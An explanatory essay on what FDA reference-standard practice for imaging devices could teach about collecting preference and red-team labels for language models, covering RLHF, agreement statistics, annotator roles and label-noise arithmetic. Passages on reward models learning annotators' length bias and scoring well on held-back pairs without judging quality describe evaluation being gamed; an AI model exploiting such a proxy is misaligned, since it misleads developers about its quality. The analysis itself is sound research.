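# What medical-imaging reference standards could teach the collection of preference and red-team data for language models

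## How medical images and language-model responses get their labels

A label is a recorded judgment about an item of data, such as that a mammogram shows a suspicious cluster in the left breast or that one chatbot answer is better than another. Developers of medical-imaging software and developers of language models both rely on labels, which often begin as somebody's opinion. In the United States, a company that wants to sell imaging software must explain to a regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), how it tested the product and against what answers. By contrast, a company that trains a language model gathers opinions on tens of thousands of responses and usually publishes little about who gave them or how it handled disagreements.

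Imaging researchers call the accepted answer for a case its reference standard, or ground truth, and call establishing it truthing. A reader is a clinician who interprets images. An annotator is a person who judges language-model responses, and an AI labeller is a model that judges them.

### One scan, from clinic to device test

A computer-assisted detection device directs the reader's attention to parts of a medical image and leaves the interpretation to the reader. For example, a program might mark any spot on a screening mammogram that might be a cluster of microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of breast cancer. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) sets out how the maker of such a program should test it.

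The maker first needs cases that were not used to develop the program. It collects them under written inclusion and exclusion criteria, for instance by taking every consecutive eligible patient at each participating hospital. Because few screened patients have cancer, the maker may add abnormal cases. The FDA allows this but warns that readers who notice the higher share of abnormal cases may read the images differently.

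The next step, truthing, is to determine whether the mammogram actually shows a cluster, where it lies and how far it extends. The answer may come from a biopsy, later examinations or clinicians who study the image. If it comes from clinicians, the FDA asks how many took part, what qualifications and experience they had, what instructions they received, what else they knew about the patient and which criteria they applied. It also asks how the maker combined their interpretations and accounted for inconsistencies between them, which the FDA calls truth variability.

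A different group of clinicians now reads the mammogram. The FDA recommends that nobody who took part in truthing also serve as a reader in the device test, because that person's readings would be scored against answers they helped set. Each reader interprets the case without the program's marks and again with them. If the two readings happen in separate sessions, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between them so that readers forget the images. In the most efficient design, every reader reads every case.

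The maker fixes a scoring rule beforehand to determine whether a reader's mark counts as a hit, perhaps by its overlap with the outline in the reference standard. The maker can then calculate readers' sensitivity (the share of diseased patients they flag) and specificity (the share of healthy patients they clear), with and without the program. The FDA wants confidence intervals that reflect variation between readers, variation between cases and, where appropriate, truth variability, meaning that the reference standard itself could have come out differently.

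### What the FDA reviews, and what it can require

The maker must send all this to the FDA before selling the device. For most detection devices the submission is a 510(k), in which the maker argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Reviewers see the study protocol, the readers' qualifications, a description of the truthing process, the scoring rule and the results. The FDA recommends that companies also submit the underlying data.

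Most of the procedure above is advice. Under US law, statutes and regulations are binding, and an FDA guidance document only describes how the agency currently thinks a company can satisfy them. The FDA states that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required, and that a company may use another approach if it meets the law.

The binding requirements are shorter than the guidance. 21 CFR 892.2070(b) sets "special controls" for medical image analyzers, including programs that find breast cancer on mammograms and nodules on chest radiographs. Makers must describe in detail the test methods and datasets they specified in advance, show that the device improves readers' performance in the intended population, and test enough cases from important subgroups. The FDA's summary of these controls includes no minimum number of truthers and no required method for settling disputes. A company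 could use a single truther without breaking any rule in that summary, but it would still have to convince a reviewer who has read the guidance.

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) covers devices with AI functions generally. It defines the reference standard as "the best available representative truth" about a case. The FDA asks companies to describe the uncertainty in that truth and how they handle equivocal cases. It also recommends that annotators work without knowing one another's decisions.

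The FDA had not finalised the draft by the start of December 2026. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version as a second-tier item. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that Tarver, the director of the agency's device centre, said staff were reviewing public comments so they could issue a final version. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the FDA moved the document up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027 in a list published on October 1, 2026. The FDA is at an earlier stage with medical devices built on generative AI, and in August it issued a discussion paper to gather views on how to regulate them (FDA, 2026).

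### One prompt, from two responses to further training

A language model begins as a base model, trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Post-training turns it into an assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) divides it into three steps: collect people's choices between pairs of responses, train a preference model on those choices, and use that model's output as the signal for reinforcement learning. Most papers call the preference model a reward model.

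Zhao (2026) illustrates the process in *Lecture 18* of a Brandeis University course on annotation, giving students a prompt that asks for a two- or three-sentence explanation of opportunity cost for a high-school student. Response A gives a textbook definition and an example about missing a concert to study, then ends with a remark on resource allocation in business. Response B is shorter and uses spending $15 on lunch as its example. Reasonable people could pick A because it is more complete, or B because it sounds more like something a teenager would listen to.

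An annotator who picks B may have done so on a graded scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic with eight points, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. The developers then reduced the eight points to a binary signal for training. The resulting preference pair consists of the prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. Lambert stresses that "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown. The pair would look the same in the file even if both explanations of opportunity cost were wrong.

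The annotator probably works for a data vendor. Lambert describes a typical contract in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that set the pattern for much later work, Zhao reports that about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of roughly 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the total was roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

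The reward model learns from these pairs to give any response a numerical score, r. Developers usually connect scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The probability that an annotator prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 2.0, the difference is −0.8 and σ(−0.8) is about 0.31, so the model predicts that annotators would prefer A 31% of the time and B 69%. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

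Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability of the responses annotators chose. Our annotator's vote for B widens the gap between the two scores, and a vote for A would have narrowed it. The formula treats a vote the same whether the annotator thought hard or clicked by mistake.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the annotators. The language model writes responses to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much. Zhao points out that as the language model changes, it writes kinds of responses that no annotator has compared, and the reward model still has to score them. Reward model fidelity is the degree to which the reward model's rankings still match those of its intended target, on both familiar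 and unfamiliar responses. Developers try to preserve it by collecting new pairs of responses from recent versions of the language model.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The labels matter just as much, and Zhao notes that there is no separate reward model to check for biases in the labels.

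### Measuring agreement

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into explaining how to commit a crime. Annotators or AI labellers then read the transcript of each attempt and assign a red-team label, which records whether the model misbehaved and how badly.

These labels are a good place to see why agreement is hard to interpret. Suppose two annotators each read the same 100 transcripts and mark them harmful or harmless, with these invented results:

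| | Annotator 2: harmful | Annotator 2: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: harmful | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Annotator 1: harmless | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of transcripts on which the two annotators gave the same answer, which here is 92%. Because both answer "harmless" 94% of the time, they would agree on about 88.7% of the transcripts (0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06) even if they assigned labels at random at those rates.

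Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa is low here because the annotators agreed on only two of the ten transcripts that at least one of them labeled harmful. If each annotator had split their labels evenly between harmful and harmless, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

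For preference pairs, chance agreement is near 50% if the developer shuffles which response appears first, because each position should then win about half the time. Zhao reports that human annotators agreed with each other about 66% of the time in AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project that simulated human feedback with AI models. Assuming an even split, that gives a kappa of about 0.32. This is nearly the same agreement beyond chance as the 92% on the invented transcripts, so anyone who compared the raw percentages would badly misjudge which labels were more consistent.

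Kappa tends to fall as a category gets rarer, even when the annotators' error rates stay the same, so readers need the full table to interpret a low value. Neither measure shows that any annotator is right. Two annotators who both favour long answers will agree closely with each other, so Zhao recommends checking for shared biases that high agreement might hide.

### Training labels and test labels

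The FDA's truthing advice applies mainly to evaluation sets, the cases that a company keeps out of training and uses only to measure performance. Most preference labels are used for training, so comparing a mammogram's careful truthing with one annotator's click does not show that language-model developers are careless.

Errors in an evaluation set misstate how well a product works, while errors in training data change the product itself. An imaging company can train its program on rough labels and still find out how well it works if it tests the program against a sound reference standard. Developers who use preference data have less of this protection. They can hold back some pairs to test the reward model, but if the same annotators labelled them, the test labels will reflect the same habits as the training labels.

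One of Zhao's classroom demonstrations uses simulated data to illustrate the problem. The program generates 1,000 preference pairs in which the longer response wins about 80% of the time, trains a simple classifier on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. The classifier sees only the lengths of the responses, but because of how the data were generated, it can still pick the winner in about 80% of the test pairs. This toy calculation doesn't measure any real dataset, but it shows that a classifier can score well on held-back pairs without assessing quality at all.

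The two fields differ less sharply than this suggests. In its 2025 draft, the FDA accepts that a reference standard may serve training, validation or both, and it asks companies to describe their development data too, but it treats the two uses differently. Companies may remove incorrect or incomplete items from training data. They should process test data only as the device will in real use, and show that they kept those data away from the development team. Some preference judgments of language-model responses are also used for evaluation, such as those collected on Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers.

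The closest counterpart to a truthed set of mammograms is therefore a preference evaluation set. The case for labeling training pairs with the same care rests on analogy, and it has to justify much more work. Giving every comparison behind InstructGPT the three independent opinions and adjudicator that a test case gets would have required at least several hundred thousand extra judgments, and it isn't obvious that they would have been more useful than new pairs.

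### How much human labelling remains in late 2026

Some of this work no longer uses human preferences, because a program can check the answer. *Lecture 5* of the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook gives the example of summing all primes below 20, where the response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77. Developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it suits mathematics and code.

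Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is now central to post-training. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline to DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, which made large-scale use of this method the main driver. By 2026, several laboratories were training separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then using them to train one general model. DeepSeek V4, from April 2026, used more than ten specialist models.

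Where no program can check the answer, developers increasingly turn to AI labellers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback as a way to avoid the bottleneck of human annotation. AI labels can also be much cheaper. By Zhao's figures, simulated labels in AlpacaFarm cost about $600, compared with $13,000 for human ones. A newer variant of this method uses rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies to each response. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in areas without checkable answers, so rubrics have not replaced preference labels there.

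Nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly how large the shift is. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. *Lecture 7* of the same course judges that synthetic data have largely replaced human-written data for the example answers used in the first stage of post-training, but that the evidence for preference data is mixed. In June 2026 *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that most providers still depended heavily on RLHF and disclosed little about how they practise it. Checkable rewards have probably displaced preference labels across much of mathematics and coding, while human and AI judgments are both used for the rest, in proportions that companies do not disclose.

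Rubrics also leave much of the labelling problem unsolved. People still have to write the criteria and establish that the AI judge applies them correctly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that rubric-based rewards depend strongly on the quality of the verifier.

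## What a label is supposed to be true of

To check whether a human or an AI judge labelled a response correctly, we need to know what would make the label wrong. This seems easy for a scan, where the label "cancer" is wrong if the patient has no cancer. It is much less clear when a judge would be wrong to prefer the shorter of two explanations of opportunity cost. What would make a label wrong determines who should give it, how to check it and what to do when people disagree.

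### Five ways to establish the truth about an image

In its 2022 guidance on detection devices, the FDA asks makers to justify their truthing process and state which of five bases it rests on. It does not match the bases to diseases, so the examples here are illustrations.

| Basis for the reference standard | Example |
|---|---|
| Output from another device | A CT scan shows whether a faint spot on a chest X-ray is really a nodule |
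| Established clinical determination, such as a biopsy or laboratory test | A pathologist examines tissue from a mass seen on a mammogram |
| Follow-up imaging | A later mammogram confirms that a breast that looked normal was free of cancer |
| Follow-up medical examination other than imaging | A doctor performs a colonoscopy to look for a polyp that appeared on a CT scan of the colon |
| Interpretation by reviewing clinicians | Neuroradiologists mark small lesions on a brain MRI |

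Biopsies, later scans and colonoscopies supply information that the original image doesn't contain. Suppose three experienced radiologists agree that a mass on a mammogram is benign, but a pathologist then finds malignant cells in it. The pathologist's finding overrides their judgment because the mammogram is only indirect evidence of the state of the tissue.

Now suppose the three radiologists were the reference standard. The cancer would enter the file as a benign mass, and a program that correctly flagged it would lose marks for a false alarm. The maker could measure how often the radiologists disagreed, but that wouldn't reveal this error, because they agreed on this case. A second panel might repeat the mistake, since it would have similar training and see the same pixels. Without some later event, such as the patient falling ill, nobody would have a reason to reopen the case.

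A biopsy can also be wrong. The needle may miss the tumour, and the pathologist has to interpret an image of cells, just as a radiologist interprets a scan. The FDA uses the term "imperfect reference standard bias" for the distortion caused when the reference procedure misclassifies some patients. A biopsy is so useful because its errors mostly have different causes from a radiologist's, so comparing the two can expose errors in either.

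The best evidence is also missing for many patients, because doctors do not take tissue from breasts that look healthy. In a hypothetical study where 100 women have cancer, readers flag 80 of them, and biopsies confirm all 80. Follow-up reveals five of the 20 missed cancers, but the other 15 remain undetected. If the maker analyses only the confirmed cancers, sensitivity appears to be 80 out of 85, or 94%, when it is really 80%. The FDA calls this verification bias. Similarly, a developer who asks experts to check only the chatbot answers that annotators doubted will miss the confident mistakes that every annotator liked.

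The labels for one case can rest on more than one basis. A biopsy can show that a mass is malignant, but somebody still has to draw its edge on the mammogram, and two careful radiologists will draw slightly different lines.

### Three jobs an annotator might be doing

What makes a preference label correct can also vary, though developers rarely specify it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority.

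An annotator who extends the designers' judgment tries to label each response as the designers would if they had time to read them all. The designers can overrule any label they dislike. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and tended to turn away prospective annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

An annotator who provides evidence gives the designers a reason to believe something they might not have known. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants in this category. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter the workers by how often they agreed.

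An authoritative choice gives designers a reason to act on it whether or not it is correct in some further sense, while evidence gives them a reason to believe that one response is better. Annotating responses does not by itself give anyone this authority. Coyne argues that a group could acquire it, as a sort of "mini-legislature", if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers consent to be bound. One of Coyne's examples is jury learning, a 2022 method in which the person deploying a classifier decides which groups of annotators, in what proportions, should determine its output. The jury's authority is limited because the person who must accept its verdict also chooses its makeup.

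Coyne argues that each role calls for a different way of choosing annotators. To extend their own judgment, designers should pick people who reproduce it and drop those who often diverge. To gather evidence about facts, they should look for expertise. If the fact is whether a response would harm somebody, they also need people from varied backgrounds, who may notice harms that outsiders miss. To study a community's views, they need either a representative sample or people who are unusually good at reading public opinion. To give annotators authority, they must select them randomly and representatively, and a developer who then removes dissenters destroys the group's only basis for that authority.

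The roles also change how developers should check the labels. Comparing annotators' answers with the designers' own makes sense when the aim is to copy the designers. Agreement between annotators is informative for that aim and for facts, because annotators who agree may be converging on the same target. Coyne advises against using either check for community views or for authority. The 66% agreement among AlpacaFarm's human annotators would be worrying if they were judging facts, but it could be an accurate record of a divided public. For community views, it would make more sense to check that the sample matches the population and that a second sample produces similar proportions.

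A small calculation shows why the method of combining votes has to change as well. Eleven annotators vote on a factual question. Each has a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will then be right about 92% of the time, which is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem and a good argument for recording a single winner. (If the annotators share a misconception, their mistakes are not independent and the gain shrinks or vanishes.)

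If eleven randomly chosen people judge whether a joke is offensive, in a community where 70% think it is, the majority will again answer "offensive" about 92% of the time. Here, though, that figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the goal is to estimate the 70–30 split. A soft label preserves the split that a majority label discards.

When annotators have the authority to decide, statistics cannot settle how to combine their labels. Majority rule is familiar, and people who lose one vote may win the next. It is harder to justify to a minority that loses every time, so Coyne holds that the choice of rule needs a moral argument. When annotators are extending the designers' judgment, a single winning label is usually enough, because the labels are meant to match the designers' view and disagreement about that view is noise.

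### Four pairs of responses

To see how much the choice of role matters, consider four preference pairs:

| Prompt and responses | What could overturn the label | Best-fitting role |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult: A answers 4 grams, B answers 8 grams | Established dosing guidance | Evidence about a fact |
| A function that finds the median of a list: A fails on lists with an even number of items, B works | Running the code | None needed for correctness |
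| How to descale a kettle: A is chatty, B is neutral, and the steps are identical | The designers' own verdict | Extension |
| Whether 16-year-olds should have the vote: A argues for it, B sets out both sides | A flaw in how the group was chosen or reached its decision | Authority |

Coyne uses medication dosage as an example of a factual matter on which designers have no advantage over their annotators. If the developers treat their own answers as the standard for the paracetamol pair, they may mark a pharmacist's correct answer as wrong. Members of the public may choose the 8-gram answer because it sounds more confident, but that dose is toxic even if a perfectly representative group votes for it. The developers should ask pharmacists or doctors, look for agreement among them and record one winner.

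Anyone can check these experts' answer against published guidance, which is an important difference from a panel reading an MRI. Medicine also has questions that can't be checked this way. If A and B recommend two accepted treatments for the same patient, the experts are weighing benefits and side effects, and a reference book may not settle which treatment is better.

The median function comes closest to a biopsy. Coyne doesn't discuss code, but the scheme extends to it. A program can run both functions, and if one crashes, it has failed regardless of how many annotators liked it. Selection then means choosing test cases, and there are no votes to combine. The tests can still be an imperfect reference standard. If they include only odd-length lists, both functions will pass and the tests will miss the error.

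No fact determines whether advice about a kettle should be chatty. Coyne argues that designers are entitled to decide this themselves, because the product is theirs and its manner reflects on them. They can train annotators in the house style, test them against the company's own choices and record a single preferred response without wronging anybody.

If the designers want the tone their users like best, Coyne says the process should follow that target. The annotators should then represent users, and the designers' own taste is no longer a suitable answer key. This change of aim may make a previously correct label for the kettle pair wrong, even though the pair is the same.

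The voting-age pair is the hardest. Annotators who extend the designers' judgment will reproduce the company's politics, or its caution. With a survey, the company would learn what the public thinks but remain free to do something else. Coyne favours authority for political controversies, because their effects fall on the community and a few designers have no special right to decide them. Under this approach, the company would convene a representative group, agree on a voting rule beforehand and accept the result.

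It is unclear which community should be represented when one chatbot serves many countries. A random sample of Americans has no obvious standing to decide how the chatbot discusses the voting age in Brazil. Coyne's own political example, whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, raises another difficulty. Coyne assigns this question to authority while acknowledging that there is an objective fact. Joe Biden won, and a representative group can't change that, so it can at most have authority over whether the model should answer.

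### When one click answers several questions

The strongest objection to the scheme is that real annotation tasks mix the roles. The two paracetamol answers would probably also differ in length, warmth and whether they told the user to see a doctor. An annotator who clicks "A is better" has combined a fact about toxicity with a judgment of style and perhaps a view about how cautious companies should be, and nobody can work out from the click which of these went into it.

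InstructGPT is an example of this. Its researchers told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that an annotator could take this to mean applying company policy, their own judgment or community standards. The researchers also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups. That question makes sense if annotators know things the researchers do not, but it fits poorly with the aim of having annotators copy the researchers' judgments. Coyne conjectures that such confusion may partly explain why annotators often agree so little, and calls for experiments on how task design affects their judgments.

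Some mixtures are worse than others. A developer cannot accept the authority of a representative group and also remove the members who disagree with it. If it advertises public input but keeps control of the answers, it can appear to share responsibility for harm that is still its own, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering". Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how the jurors were selected.

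Coyne answers the objection by splitting annotation into dimensions and running a separate process for each. For the paracetamol pair, pharmacists would judge the dose and annotators trained in the house style would judge the tone. A representative group could decide in general how readily the model should send people to a doctor.

Some experimental evidence supports asking annotators separate questions. Coyne cites a 2024 comparison of preference-training methods by Ivison and colleagues as confirming that labels for separate aspects of a response outperform overall labels. The further claim that each question should have its own kind of annotator is supported by argument rather than experiment.

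Splitting costs more, and eventually the developer has to put the pieces back together. Suppose the correct paracetamol answer is curt, scoring 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for warmth, and the dangerous one is friendly, scoring 0 and 0.9. With a weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on warmth, the correct answer wins only if

w + 0.2(1 − w) > 0.9(1 − w)

This requires w to be above about 0.41. At any lower weight, training would reward the answer that could destroy somebody's liver.

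Coyne responds that an overall click already contains weights of this kind. That is convincing, since a developer can at least inspect weights it has written down, while those behind a click are hidden and may vary between annotators. Coyne adds that developers can ask whether designers or a representative group should set the weights, or whether they should be based on evidence. This shifts the problem from judging answers to choosing weights without solving it. A weighted sum may also be the wrong tool for medical answers, because no amount of warmth should make up for a toxic dose. The developer could instead require the dose to be right before counting tone.

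Imaging companies already do something similar on a smaller scale when they combine a biopsy result with a clinician's outline under a scoring rule fixed in advance. Language-model developers could also write their scoring rules in advance. The argument for this rests on an analogy, but doing it would take very little effort.

### The FDA's ideas for open-ended answers

The FDA now faces this problem with language models, because companies want to sell medical devices that converse. In a discussion paper released on August 18, 2026, the agency says that test methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices. A mammography program either marks the cluster or doesn't, but a chatbot can give sound advice about chest pain in many ways.

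The paper has little official weight. The FDA says on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not convey even its proposed expectations for evidence. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington, warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The comment period closed on October 19. The agency received more than 500 comments, which offered competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

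*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the two stages of testing under consideration. Benchmarking would test the finished device outside the clinic, using reusable tests. Clinical confirmation would then test it in more realistic conditions, for example by running it silently alongside ordinary care or having clinicians adjudicate its handling of cases.

Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA suggests comparing many of these devices with either a panel of qualified clinicians "whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care" or the median clinician in practice.

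Coyne's distinctions help show how these differ. The standard of care depends partly on what competent clinicians accept, so a panel that describes it is giving evidence about its own profession's norms. The panel is much harder to overrule on that question than three radiologists are about a tumour. Whether the accepted care helps patients is a separate question. Doctors used to prescribe bed rest for back pain, and a consensus panel at the time would have endorsed it, but trials later showed that patients did better by staying active.

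The median clinician is a pass mark, not a reference standard. To find out whether a chatbot does as well as a typical doctor, someone has to score both sets of answers against a reference standard. The pass mark also depends on which doctors are chosen. A device might match the median family doctor on heart disease but fall well short of the median cardiologist, and the FDA acknowledges that it has to consider whether generalists or specialists are the right comparison.

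That leaves a lot of responsibility with the adjudicators. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA wants companies to set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, use rubrics validated by experts or based on clinical guidelines, and choose adjudicators independent of both the device company and the developer of the underlying model. The same expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

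Innolitics is a consultancy that builds such AI judges and has asked the FDA since 2024 to accept them, so it reads the sentence as good news. That reading is too optimistic, because the sentence applies a condition to AI judges without settling when one is good enough. Models from independent companies can also make the same mistakes. They may have learned the same medical misconception from the same web pages, much as two panels can misread the same mammogram.

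Open-ended answers also make it harder to separate setting the standard from applying it. *Clinical Performance Assessment* treats these as separate steps. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes human evaluation as relying on experts both to establish the reference standard and to evaluate the output. An expert who reads a fluent answer before deciding what a good answer must contain may accept advice they would not have given. Writing the rubric before anyone sees the device's answers would reduce that risk.

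Some responses to the paper concern this gap. Lenz objects that the FDA does not discuss how companies should arrive at the design requirements from which acceptance criteria follow, and argues that it should do so before discussing risk and testing. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks the agency to assess specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to escalate, and to avoid broad claims of "competency". Companies have an obvious interest in narrower tests, but the suggestion has merit for truthing because different tasks allow different kinds of proof.

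The ten benchmarking elements that Innolitics lists illustrate this. One covers quantitative work, including drug doses adjusted for a patient's weight, where a calculation from the prescribing rules can take precedence over any panel's judgment. Another covers recognizing emergencies. In a retrospective test, a company could check its device's advice against what later happened to the patient, as an imaging company uses follow-up to confirm a clear mammogram. A third includes empathy, where patients can give the best evidence and a unanimous panel of specialists could easily be wrong.

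## How label errors reach the reward model

Even when a preference pair has a right answer, as with the two paracetamol doses, annotators sometimes choose the wrong one. The damage depends less on how often they do this than on whether they err in the same direction. Careless errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out, so a reward model can learn the right ranking from a large enough dataset even if many of its labels are wrong. Errors that come from a shared preference for flattery or confident wording don't cancel out, and collecting more labels reinforces them.

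### Random flips

Let p be the probability that an annotator prefers A to B, and e the probability that the recorded label is the reverse of that preference. The file shows a vote for A in two cases: the annotator preferred A and the label is right, or the annotator preferred B and the label is wrong. Adding the two gives

observed rate for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses the same expression. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general expression with a separate error rate for each direction, which reduces to this one when the two rates are equal.

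With e at 0.20, a 90% preference is recorded as 74% and a 70% preference as 62%, while an even split stays even. Other preferences move towards 50%, but none crosses it as long as e is below one half. In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of p corresponds to a score gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), so the gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05 for the 90% preference and from 0.85 to 0.49 for the 70% preference. The better response still has the higher score in both cases, and the gap is still larger for the 90% preference.

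Larger gaps shrink more, though. At this error rate, no response can win more than 80% of its recorded votes, so no gap can exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. A 99% preference should produce a gap of 4.60 but produces 1.35, only slightly more than the 1.05 for a 90% preference. The reward model therefore loses most of the distinction between a poor answer and a very bad one.

Random flips also raise the number of labels a developer needs. The developer can conclude that A is better only if the observed rate exceeds 50% by more than sampling error. Flips multiply the rate's distance from 50% by (1 − 2e), and sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) contains an error bound for preference training that implies the same growth,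 apart from a logarithmic factor. Buying more labels is therefore an alternative to any practice that reduces random error.

### Scoring a reward model against imperfect labels

The same arithmetic affects evaluation. If a reward model ranks a share a of the pairs correctly, and random errors affect a share e of the evaluation labels, the model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

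measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a label error rate e of 0.20, a measured accuracy of 70% means a true accuracy of (0.70 − 0.20)/0.60, or 83%. A perfect reward model would score only 80%. Two reward models whose true accuracies differ by ten points would appear six points apart, so a developer using a small evaluation set could easily pick the worse one.

The correction works only if the reward model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. If the annotators' bias toward long answers made 20% of the evaluation labels wrong, and the reward model has learned exactly the same bias, it will score 100% although its true accuracy is 80%. A developer who sees only the score cannot tell whether label errors have raised or lowered it.

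To estimate e, a developer can have two annotators label the same pairs. If both err independently at rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 63% gives an e of about 0.25, and the 66% among AlpacaFarm's annotators gives about 0.22.

| Error rate e | Agreement between two annotators | How a 90% preference appears | Labels needed | Measured score of a perfect reward model |
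|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 1× | 100% |
| 0.10 | 82% | 82% | 1.6× | 90% |
| 0.20 | 68% | 74% | 2.8× | 80% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 70% | 4× | 75% |
| 0.40 | 52% | 58% | 25× | 60% |

The agreement column is valid only if every disagreement is an error. Annotators whose preferences split 78 to 22 on every pair would also produce 66% agreement, even if they never misclicked. Shared mistakes raise agreement, which makes the estimate of e too low.

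Estimates from software are no easier to interpret. Pan, Yang and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable label errors, on five public datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a collection of human preferences. If 48% of labels were random flips, a developer would need more than 500 times as many labels as if none were flipped. The flagged labels are more likely a mix of errors and cases where people disagree.

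### What happens when researchers spoil the labels

Experimenters have tested these calculations by reversing some labels on purpose. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on three preference datasets after reversing the labels on none, 20% or 40% of the pairs. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response, so guessing scores 50%.

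| Training data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |

Flipping labels at random greatly reduced the accuracy of reward models trained on the carefully curated Skywork data, but flipping 20% made little difference with the other two datasets. The results of Zhang and colleagues' filtering method make this more puzzling. The method trains two reward models side by side, and each selects the pairs that look most reliable for the other to learn from. On HH-RLHF with no added flips, filtering raised RewardBench accuracy from 66.5% to 77.6%, whereas flipping a fifth of the labels lowered it by less than one point. If the dataset's own faults were mostly random, the two effects should have been closer in size. Some of those faults may be consistent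 biases, or the filter may favour easy pairs that resemble RewardBench's.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a gentler decline in *Beyond Binary Preferences* when they replaced labels on a seven-point scale with random ones. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. These replacement rates aren't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' flip rates, because a random label often agrees with the original preference by chance. On a seven-point scale with a tie in the middle, replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of the clear preferences.

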